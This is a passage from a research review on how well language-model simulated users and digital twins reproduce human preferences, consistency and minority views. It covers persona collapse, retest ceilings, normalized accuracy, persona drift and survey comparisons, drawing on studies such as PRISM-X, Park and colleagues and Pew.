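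The paper also reports that following the persona prompt closely can exaggerate differences. In the models that did this best, personas assigned a high level of a trait scored more than 6 standard deviations above those assigned a low level, and in one model the gap was 13.7. The paper compares this with typical group differences of 0.1 to 0.5 among people. That comparison is too harsh, because the personas were selected for being high or low on the trait itself. If scores follow a normal distribution, real people in the top and bottom thirds for a trait differ by about 4 within-group standard deviations, which is still less than the models' gaps. Such a simulator would make users seem easier to tell apart than they are, which would favor a personalized method.

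One weakness of the study is that its personas were random combinations of attributes instead of representing the people in the comparison group. However, when Qwen3-32B received those people's own profiles, its answers still fell into separate clusters while the human answers spread out evenly. Most of the models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and none were GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

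### When longer personas reduce variety

Writing more detailed personas to counter persona collapse can make it worse. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that specified only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style, background and other attributes. At each stage, they measured the average distance between a model's internal representations of different personas. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, this distance fell from 14.38 with age and gender alone to 5.90 with the most detailed personas.

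Internal distances are only indirect evidence, since two personas could have similar representations and still make different choices. The researchers also tested predictions of real behavior, such as whether people would open the links in a marketing email or respond to a tweet. Predictions from personas with only an age and gender averaged 61.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.7% with detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% with those written by experts.

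This seems to contradict SCOPE, where richer profiles improved accuracy. One possible explanation is that SCOPE added what a particular person had said about themselves, while the marketing study added attributes of an imagined customer type, which might lead the model toward a stereotype. The studies also measured different things. A fuller profile can bring each persona a little closer to its person while making the personas more alike, as in the survey simulations by Wang and colleagues described earlier. For predicting which AI answers a user prefers, a few of the user's past choices may help more than a longer description. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 57.8% of PRISM choices from examples of the user's past choices and 53.8% from a written persona alone, although the difference was less clear with smaller models.

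### From products and personality tests to AI answers

None of these population studies measured preferences between AI answers, and there is reason to expect different results for those preferences. Shoppers differ in needs and budgets as well as taste. Someone comparing two answers to their own question has a narrower choice, and people share many preferences about answers, such as favoring specific answers over vague ones. If preferences between AI answers vary less, the same personas could cover more of them. A personalized method would still need to learn the remaining variation, and the results from PersonalRewardBench suggest that simulators have trouble predicting it.

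Judgments of AI answers should be easier to simulate than product ratings, because the persona reads the same text as the person did, whereas to rate a product it has to imagine using it. Personality questionnaires are even less like judging AI answers. They ask people to describe themselves on a scale, and some of the variation in responses reflects habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. A simulator that lacks those habits might still choose realistically between two AI answers.

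Findings about demographics have more direct support because they hold for choices between AI answers as well as for the SCOPE survey. Adding demographics to a prompt changed accuracy on PRISM choices by about 1 percentage point or less, with both o3 and the Llama judges in the table above. The closest evidence on persona collapse for AI answers comes from PersonalLLM and PRISM-X. In PersonalLLM, a reward model given different persona prompts mostly picked the same answers, and in PRISM-X, simulated users wrote overly similar messages. A direct test of collapse would place PRISM participants and their personas in one preference space, as *The Persona Fidelity Gap* did with Amazon customers, and measure how many participants the personas cover.

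## Repeated measurement of people and simulators

The tests in the previous section treat each recorded choice as the right answer, but a person who sees the same two replies again may choose differently. Asking people twice shows how often they repeat their choice, and that rate is the human ceiling for simulators.

When a person answers the same question differently the second time, the two answers alone don't explain the change. The person may have clicked carelessly, noticed something different, or changed their mind. More than two measurements can help separate these causes. If answers a month apart agree as often as answers a day apart, the disagreement is probably noise, whereas agreement that falls as the gap grows suggests a real change. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found a change that is probably real: participants asked for personalized guidance in 42% of their instructions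 in 2023 and 50% in 2025.

Some people may have no preference until they are asked for one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which PRISM participants scored an identical exchange more than once and their scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the content gave the person nothing to have an opinion about, and another 14 as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

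These labels are the researchers' interpretations of the content. PRISM also showed several replies side by side, so the greeting might have scored 10 next to better replies and 100 next to worse ones. The 44 cases are not evidence of how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. In a wider set of 683 pairs of very similar exchanges, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs.

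### How often people repeat a choice between AI answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

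With so few judgments, the true overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%. The other 32% were not all reversals, because answering "about the same" also counted as failing to repeat the choice. The overall rate is close to the 68.8% from PRISM-X, which comes from a single sitting, but this is a coincidence.

A rate of 68% is compatible with fairly strong preferences. The person in the first section, who picks the same answer four times out of five, has the same rate. People can therefore have stable individual tastes even when their choices are noisy, but finding those tastes takes a lot of data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants and found stable differences between participants in how much weight they gave to several concrete features of an answer, especially its length. However, the median participant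 had held only six conversations, too few to estimate these personal weights well. A simulator built from such a short record starts with a poor estimate of the person, however capable the language model is.

### Simulators that are too stable, or unstable in other ways

Simulators often give more consistent answers than people do when questioned repeatedly. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 31 language models by having each one play the same 30 survey respondents 20 times. It measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in answers that comes from differences between respondents rather than between repeats. The models' scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models matched or exceeded a published figure of 0.78 for people. A model could score this well even if its answers for each respondent were consistently wrong.

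Rerunning the same prompt also doesn't show how much the results change when the prompt changes. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) tested personalized models by having language models play a persona and judge pairs of outputs. Repeated judgments were mostly consistent, but swapping the order of the two outputs changed the verdict for 16.5% to 36.3% of inputs, depending on the test. PRISM-X found a similar position bias.

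They also paraphrased the persona descriptions, and five of the six main results held. For a persona called Ward, however, the share of verdicts that depended on order rose from 49% to 73%, and the model personalized for Ward won only 34.5% of the 119 comparisons that still had a clear verdict. The reported win rates exclude ties and order-dependent verdicts, so the win rate alone does not show that most of Ward's comparisons were excluded.

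People are sensitive to wording too. In a dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues also analyzed, a person's scores for two equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. But there the question was reworded, whereas rewording a persona prompt changes only the description of the user, which has no equivalent when the user is a real person. A reliability check on a simulator should therefore repeat the same prompt and also vary the persona's wording and the order of the options.

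### Normalized accuracy

Normalized accuracy divides a simulator's agreement with a person by the person's agreement with their own answers when asked again. The best-known example is the 85% figure in the first section, from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. GPT-4o then received each person's full transcript and answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Its answers matched the person's 68.85% of the time. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their answers, and 68.85/81.25 is about 0.85.

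In a revised version of the paper, the researchers repeated the simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. They also reported the accuracy of predicting the most common answer to each question for everyone. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the average accuracies.

| Predictor | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
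|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The predictor in the top row uses no information about any individual, yet its normalized accuracy is 75%. On many survey questions most people agree, so a simulator can collect most of its score without distinguishing one person from another. The last column removes this advantage by measuring how far a predictor gets from 59.3% toward 79.5%. By that standard, demographics add almost nothing, while interviews still add a great deal. This is good evidence that a detailed account of someone's life helps to predict their survey answers. (Three of the researchers have since cofounded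 a company that develops such simulations.)

The same participants also played economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, but the interviews did not help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations had an average error of 0.27 to 0.29. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21.

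Normalized accuracy can also rise when participants are less consistent. A simulator that is right 57% of the time scores 71% if participants repeat 80% of their answers, but 95% if they hurry and repeat only 60%. A longer wait before the second survey can have the same effect. For 108 of 131 questions, the consistency of Park's participants over two weeks was higher than the reliability estimated from earlier surveys taken two years apart.

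The problem is worse for choices between two AI answers, where guessing is right half the time. With a ceiling of 68%, a coin toss has a normalized accuracy of 74%. The language-model judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 59.6% of the clear preferences, which is close to the score from always guessing the more common choice. Dividing by the 73.9% retest rate for such preferences gives a normalized accuracy of 81%, which looks respectable. A paper that reports normalized accuracy should therefore also give the raw accuracy, the human retest rate and the score of a predictor that ignores the individual.

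*Twin-2K-500* (2025) later applied a similar approach to 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions over four surveys. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the resulting digital twins had a raw accuracy of 71.7%. As described in the first section, these twins came close to the human ceiling but matched real people's answers to new material only weakly.

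Part of the explanation is how researchers score the answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compared the twins with their human counterparts in 19 new studies, gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. A twin that always answered 4 would never score below 0.5. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that twins with a full profile scored 0.748 on this measure and twins with only demographics scored 0.746. Adding hundreds of answers about a person raised the score by only 0.002, which could mean that the twins failed to use them or that the measure is too lenient to show the difference.

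### Reliability of averages and samples

Some studies use the term "test–retest" even though nobody answered twice. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) reported that simulated shoppers achieved 90% of human test–retest reliability. The researchers, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 responses in total. They gave GPT-4o a shopper's demographics and a product concept, and asked it to write a sentence or two about whether it would buy the product. They then converted the text into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing its meaning with reference statements.

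The 90% comes from a calculation with product averages:

1. Split the real respondents to each survey at random into two halves, and calculate each half's average rating of the product.
2. Correlate the two sets of averages across the 57 products. Repeating this over 2,000 random splits gives the ceiling.
3. Correlate the simulated averages with the real ones, and divide by the ceiling.

The two halves contain different people, so the ceiling measures how well one group of shoppers predicts another group's averages. The result supports using the simulation to rank products, a form of aggregate validity, but it does not show that any simulated shopper agrees with the person it represents.

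A high correlation does not guarantee a realistic spread of answers either. When the models gave a number directly, their correlation reached 80% of the ceiling even though they mostly answered 3, while most real shoppers answered 4 or 5. Removing the demographics from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts brought the distribution of ratings very close to the human one but reduced the correlation from 92% of the ceiling to 50%.

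Whole samples can also be reliable without being accurate. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr (2026) ran the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves (described on their research center's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*). They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, totaling 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

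The synthetic samples' stability depended on how the researchers generated them. Producing many respondents from a single prompt gave an average consistency of 0.59 between waves, and generating respondents one after another gave 0.75. The most elaborate procedure, which created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a full sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions, and the better procedures improved it much less than they improved consistency. The same method winning on a simulated benchmark three weeks in a row is therefore weak evidence that people would also choose it.

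### Persona drift

A simulated user can also change during a conversation. In persona drift, the language model gradually or suddenly stops behaving like the person in its prompt. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after one piece of advice, or a simulated student may adopt whatever learning style the teacher prefers.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measured drift in simulated patients, students and chat partners, over conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A language-model judge calculated three scores, each from 0 to 1:

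- **Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of the simulated user's messages that fit the persona prompt.
- **Line-to-line consistency** is the share of messages that contradict none of the user's earlier messages.
- **Q&A consistency** uses questions about the persona, such as whether this person enjoys crowds. At each turn, the judge answers them from the conversation so far, and the score is the share of answers that match the persona prompt.

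Line-to-line and prompt-to-line consistency can differ widely. In open-ended conversation, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.99 on the first but only 0.62 on the second. It rarely contradicted itself but often contradicted its persona, so a coherent transcript may still portray the wrong person.

To reduce drift, the researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning, rewarding each message for prompt-to-line consistency. Compared with the untrained model, the consistency score rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients, and it stayed high in longer conversations.

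Some of this improvement may be specific to the measure, because the same score was both the reward and the main test. Human ratings of ten conversations supported the result, but consistency is hard for people to judge. Raters agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, less often than they agreed with the automated judge. A simulator can also easily get a perfect prompt-to-line score by repeating the persona's details in every message, and the simulated users in PRISM-X already repeated such details too much.

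Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified changes. A real patient may feel somewhat better after a good session, and a simulated patient trained never to improve could not be used to tell a helpful counselor from a useless one. *SPASM* (2026) measures change more directly by asking the simulated user the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before and during a conversation, then calculating how much the meaning of the answers has changed. To learn whether a real person's answers would change as much, researchers would need to ask real people the same questions before and after similar conversations.

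### Whether a simulator should copy human inconsistency

The best reason for simulators to copy people's inconsistency is that personalization methods have to learn from inconsistent people. Suppose a user prefers short answers and picks the shorter one 80% of the time. A method that adapts after a single choice identifies this preference correctly 80% of the time, and one that follows the majority of five choices does so 94% of the time. If a simulated user always picks the shorter answer, both methods are always right, and the first looks better because it adapts sooner.

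Leaving out inconsistent people can also change whose views count. In the harm-rating data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a typical persona prompt would give a simulator almost no basis for reproducing it.

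However, noise makes it harder to find out which reply suits someone better. Ideally, a researcher would ask a real person several times and average the answers. A stable simulator would make this repetition unnecessary if it had the right preference. Some human inconsistency also comes from irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, and a test that copied these effects could reward a method for exploiting them.

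*Twin-2K-500* points out that digital twins raise a similar question. People judged a doctor's decision to operate more favorably when the operation had succeeded, even though that version of the story involved a greater risk. The twins approved of the decision about equally in both versions, which may have been fairer to the doctor but made them worse at predicting what people would say.

In personalization tests, how consistent a simulated user is should depend on how it is used. When a method learns from the simulated user's choices, those choices should be as inconsistent as a real person's, or the test will make learning look too easy. Final judgments of which reply suits the user better can be more consistent than a person's, unless the researcher wants to predict how often people will choose that reply.

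A good target is for simulated users to repeat their choices about as often as people do on the same pairs of answers, with most of the changes on pairs where people's preferences are weak. Adding random errors at a fixed rate would be a crude way to imitate people, since they seem to change their minds more often about slight preferences than about strong ones.

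## Survey comparisons and minority views

Opinion surveys record far more human answers than any dataset of judgments about AI replies, and they usually include the respondents' demographics. Researchers can have a language model play the respondents and compare its answers with the real ones, group by group. This practice is called silicon sampling, and *Synthetic respondents*, an online guide to the research, distinguishes reproducing a group's answers from predicting a particular person's. Both matter for testing personalization because it has most to offer people whose preferences a pooled model overrides, and a simulator that leaves those people out cannot test whether a method serves them.

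### Three kinds of minority view

The phrase "minority view" can mean the typical view of a small demographic group, an opinion that few people in the whole population hold, or dissent within a group. A simulator can get one of these right and another wrong.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 users belong to a small group. In that group, 70 people prefer formal answers and 30 prefer informal ones. Of the other 900 users, 90 prefer formal answers. The group's typical preference is therefore for formal answers. That preference is unpopular overall, with 160 supporters, most of them outside the group. The 30 group members who prefer informal answers disagree with most of their group but agree with most of the population.

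| Source of preferences | Small group preferring formal answers | Whole population preferring formal answers | Dissenters with the right preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 70% | 16% | 30 of 30 |
| Simulator that gives everyone their group's most common preference | 100% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| Simulator that ignores groups and picks formal 16% of the time | 16% | 16% | about 25 of 30 |
| Simulator that picks at random with the right split in each group | 70% | 16% | about 9 of 30 |

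The simulator that ignores groups matches the population total exactly but badly misrepresents the small group. It assigns most dissenters the correct preference only because it assigns nearly everyone a preference for informal answers. The last simulator matches every percentage but still assigns most dissenters the wrong preference.

The simulator that gives everyone their group's most common preference would also overstate how well stereotyping works. One stereotyping method gives formal answers to everyone in the small group and informal answers to everyone else. It satisfies 880 real users, compared with 840 for a pooled model that is always informal, so its true gain is 4 percentage points. It satisfies all 1,000 simulated users, compared with 900 for the pooled model, so its gain appears to be 10 points. A method that learned each person's own preference would satisfy all 1,000 real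 users, but in the simulation it would only tie with the stereotyping method.

### How polls of simulated people misjudge groups

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, published an experiment in which digital twins answered surveys in place of people. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

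Republicans are a large group, so group size can't be the only reason for these errors. Simulations that wrongly show everyone agreeing are a problem for all three kinds of minority view, because they remove the people who disagree. Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion in its own polling. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, had already warned in May that simulations stereotype groups and understate disagreement (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026)).

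Verasight, a company that surveys human panels and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, has found similar problems. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, it tested a system called THESEUS, which came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, THESEUS was off by as much as 12.8 points.

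Its errors for party groups were larger than its errors for the population:

| Group | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.6 |
| Independents | 10.4 |
| Republicans | 11.7 |
| Democrats | 13.8 |

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total, as they did with the simulated shoppers in the first section. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

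An earlier Verasight study, from 2025, showed the same pattern. According to Verasight's later *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the study's simulated samples came within 4 points of real totals on common political questions, but their errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. An excerpt on the statistics blog FlowingData gives a lower subgroup average of about 8 points, with errors of up to 15 points for Black respondents on disapproval of Trump.

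Some of the error for small groups comes from the human survey. If a survey includes 40 people from a group that is evenly split on a question, the standard error of the group's result is about 8 points. Even a simulator that matched the group's true opinion exactly would appear to be wrong by about 6 points on average. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 30-point miss unless the group was tiny, but a fair comparison between large and small groups has to allow for it.

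Simulated respondents can also miss unpopular answers. In the 2025 study, the models almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* used a language model to predict each of 2,000 US adults' survey answers from their demographics, on questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers. Some options that more than 5% of people chose were chosen by fewer than 1% of the simulated respondents. In a test of personalized replies, a simulated user might similarly never say that two answers are equally good.

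### Digital twins with hundreds of answers

Demographics say little about a person, so a richer profile might fix these errors. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, which reports the 19 new studies mentioned in the previous section. They gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text. The 1,784 participants and their digital twins then answered the same new questions on subjects such as politics, privacy and hiring algorithms, and the studies measured 164 outcomes in total.

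| Information given to the model | Accuracy, with credit for near misses | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins captured something about individuals. The full record improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics might both answer 3, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the twins with full records put the two people in the right order.

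For personalization, ranking users correctly could be more useful than matching their exact answers. If a simulator correctly ranks users by how much technical detail they want but overestimates the amount for everyone, its estimates could be corrected. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variance between people.

The twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of a twin given a person's full record differed from that person's by 0.252 on average. They differed by 0.175 from those of a model given no information about the person, and by 0.132 from those of a twin given only the demographics. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers and relied heavily on demographics when they departed from those answers.

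The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits. The result for moderates may partly come from how accuracy was measured. When someone answers in the middle of a scale, their twin can be off by at most half the scale, but when they answer at one end, it can be off by the whole scale.

The team also tried the newer models GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation was still only 0.232, and it came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) reduced to zero.

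The interview-based simulations by Park and colleagues, described in the previous section, were more successful. With demographics alone, Claude Opus 5.5 matched a generic simulation's answers 75% of the time and the answers of the person it was simulating 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, it matched the generic simulation less often (64%) and the person more often (73%).

One likely reason for the difference is that the studies asked different kinds of questions. Even without the overlapping questions, the survey that Park and colleagues used covers many of the same topics as a long conversation about someone's life. Peng and colleagues used new experiments that were less closely related to the information in the twins' records. The choice of model and the interviews themselves may also have contributed.

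Richer profiles also made accuracy more equal across several groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, matching the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, and the gap by income fell from 3.7 to 2.6. Only the gap by religious attendance grew, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

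Gaps in individual accuracy by race were small, between 1.8 and 3.6 points. This is compatible with Pew's finding of large errors for Black adults, because a simulator's accuracy on individuals is a different measure from its accuracy in estimating a group's opinion. For example, a simulator could get 20% of people wrong in each of two groups. If its errors canceled out in the first group but all went in the same direction in the second, only its estimate of the second group's opinion would be wrong, by 20 points.

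### Why a model might misportray and flatten a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) proposed two explanations in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models are now old, but the explanations may still apply to newer ones because they concern how language models learn.

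Misportrayal means that a model describes a group as outsiders see it. Most text does not state its author's identity, and a text that mentions blind people, for example, may well be by someone who can see. A model trained on such text can't easily separate what blind people say from what others say about them. To test for misportrayal, researchers collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders asked to imitate them. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

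Flattening means portraying a group's members as too alike. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson trace this to training that rewards a model for producing likely text, which favors the most common view in a group over less common ones.

This part of the argument needs a qualification. A model that had learned to predict text perfectly would give a view held by 30% of a group a probability of 30%, and drawing answers at those probabilities would preserve the disagreement. But researchers often draw answers at a lower temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, a temperature of T changes the first probability to

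p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

A view with a probability of 70% appears 77% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 84% of the time at 0.5, and always at zero. Raising the temperature only partly fixes this, because it adds variety without making the right simulated users disagree. This may be why Peng and colleagues got their best correlation at zero.

Later training can also narrow a model's answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studied "incongruous" personas, which combine traits that rarely go together in survey data, such as political liberalism and support for higher military spending. Models were 9.7% less steerable toward these personas than toward more typical ones, and sometimes expressed the stereotypical view despite the instructions. Models trained on human feedback followed personas better overall but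 expressed a narrower range of views.

Incongruous personas directly test whether a model can simulate dissent within a group. The test is an easy one because the prompt states the unusual view, whereas a simulator in a personalization test often has to infer the view from other information about the person.

Park and colleagues ran a harder test with a current model. They checked whether each simulation agreed more with the person or with a prediction based on that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on participants' one-paragraph descriptions of themselves leaned toward the demographic prediction by 15.6 points. Those based on interviews and survey answers leaned toward the person by 3.6 points. Stereotyping is therefore not inevitable, but a short self-description did not prevent it.

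Persona details that a language model invents may bias simulated opinions. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions make simulated opinions more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean when the details came from participants' own interviews and answers. The source of the details may explain the difference. If so, that would be a problem for benchmarks such as PERSONA and PersonaLens, where a language model fills in much of the profile.

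### Which data help with small groups

Adding detail to personas doesn't necessarily help, even when the detail comes from real people. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) wrote personas from people's movie reviews, shopping histories and survey answers. For each demographic group, they prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet with each of 30 matching personas, asked how likely that persona was to choose each answer, and averaged the results. They then calculated the total variation distance from the real group's answers, which is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match.

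On the General Social Survey, this share was 16.9% with no information about the respondents. Naming one attribute, such as sex, lowered it to 15.1%. Personas from movie reviews left it at 16.9%, and personas from shopping histories gave 16.3%. Personas that Claude invented for each group did worse than the single attribute on four of the study's five surveys.

One cause was that the system had to guess each persona's group. Someone's taste in films is weak evidence of their age or politics, so many personas represented the wrong group. Correct demographic labels improved the results substantially. The best personas came from people's answers to other questions in the same survey, and these personas improved results most for small groups.

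For personalized alignment, the closest equivalent to data from the same survey would be a user's earlier choices between AI answers. This fits PersonalRewardBench's results, where the largest model predicted choices better from past choices than from a written persona. However, Lee and colleagues measured how well simulations matched whole groups, so their study does not show whether the personas for small groups captured the right individuals.

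### Whether exaggerated and understated differences conflict

Pew found that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between groups, while Peng and colleagues found that their answers vary too little. Both findings can be true because the spread of answers in a population combines differences between groups with differences within them. If a simulator makes the members of each group too alike, the total spread can shrink even while the groups move further apart.

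The results from Park and colleagues allow a rough calculation of both effects. They measured the standard deviation of answers to each question, s, and the correlation between attitudes and political ideology, r. The difference between liberals and conservatives is proportional to r × s, and the standard deviation among people with the same ideology is s√(1 − r²). The last two rows of the table apply these formulas to the averages, as if those described a typical question, and assume that ideology is equally varied in each population.

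| Measure | Participants | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall spread of answers | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Difference between liberals and conservatives, relative to participants | 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Spread among people with the same ideology, relative to participants | 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

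When people were simulated from demographics alone, liberals and conservatives were about 50% further apart than real ones, and people with the same ideology differed only 60% as much as real people do. Interviews and survey answers reduced both errors but did not eliminate them. The SCOPE survey also found that personas with similar demographics agreed with one another more than real people with similar demographics do.

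Verasight's result is harder to reconcile with Pew's. Verasight found that THESEUS pulled every party group toward an even split, which would normally bring opposing parties closer together. Pew found exaggerated differences between groups. The distinction between overall spread and group differences does not explain this disagreement, because both results concern the distance between groups.

The way simulated people choose their answers might distort differences between groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, and that each simulated person gives their group's most common answer. Agreement becomes 100% and 0%, so a gap of 20 points grows to 100. But if the real figures are 60% and 90%, both groups show 100% agreement, and a gap of 30 points disappears. The same simulator would exaggerate some differences, erase others, and make some answers look universal.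 If uncertainty about each group instead moved the simulator's estimates toward 50%, both gaps would shrink.

These are only possible explanations. The two organizations tested different systems, and the errors also vary with the language model. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o, given only demographics, compressed the spread of answers very little, unlike Claude Opus 5.5. A study could test the explanation by giving several simulators the same questions and plotting each simulated gap between groups against the real one. Averaging over all questions would not be enough, because exaggerated and erased gaps could cancel out.

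If simulated groups differ from each other more than real groups do, or vary less internally, a method that guesses preferences from demographics will look better in a personalization test than it should. If the simulated groups differ from each other too little, the test will hide a real benefit of adapting to them. A researcher therefore can't correct for simulation error by assuming that it always makes personalization look better, or always worse.

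### Evidence from outside the United States

Most of this evidence comes from American surveys in English, which are probably well covered in language models' training data. Park and colleagues say it remains open whether interviews and surveys would help as much in other languages and cultures. *Synthetic respondents* lists cross-national studies in which simulated respondents defaulted to American or European views, relied on cultural stereotypes and varied too little.

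Results from Germany are more encouraging. Kinzinger (2026) built digital twins from the Socio-Economic Panel, a German household survey, and tested them on questions withheld from the twins. The best version reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 with the real answers. Letting the model reason before answering improved the correlation but not the accuracy.

The German correlation is much higher than the 0.20 from the American twins, but the German test used questions from the same survey as its twins' records, while the American test used new experiments. The South Korean persona panel did poorly on differences between groups. Because these studies used different questions and methods, they can't show how accuracy varies between countries. Measuring that would require a test with the same questions and the same kind of profile in each country.

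### From survey answers to preferences about AI answers

Opinion surveys can reveal that a simulator stereotypes groups or leaves out dissent, because its answers can be compared with those of thousands of real people. Surveys are less informative when a simulator does well. THESEUS did best on questions that pollsters ask constantly, and a language model may have learned the published results. Peng and colleagues found a sign of such learning when their twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a default option in a classic, widely published experiment but not in a new version. Hardly any published data show which AI answers different groups prefer, so errors on new questions are probably a better guide to how well simulators would predict these preferences.

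The twins' results also varied with the kind of question. Their answers correlated more strongly with people's on questions about how people interact with technology, which is encouraging. The correlation was lower when participants had to judge something good or bad, when they saw different versions of a question, and when the subject was political. These conditions also occur in a test of personalized replies, which asks people for evaluations, shows each person different material, and will include some political conversations.

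Some biases could favor one method over another. The twins found targeted online content less intrusive than people did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Simulated users with this bias might object too little when an assistant brings up something from an old conversation, and would then overrate a personalized method that real users find invasive. The pooled model's ratings would not be inflated in this way, because it has no personal history to bring up.

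Survey options differ mainly in the opinions they express, but many people who disagree about politics may still agree on what makes an AI answer good. A simulator could therefore miss political dissent and still predict a preference for a clearer explanation, or reproduce a group's politics but fail to predict whether its members like short answers. For the same reason, PersonalLLM's check against opinion surveys may not show how well its simulated users predict preferences between AI answers. The check also compared only whole populations, so it could not detect missing dissent within groups.

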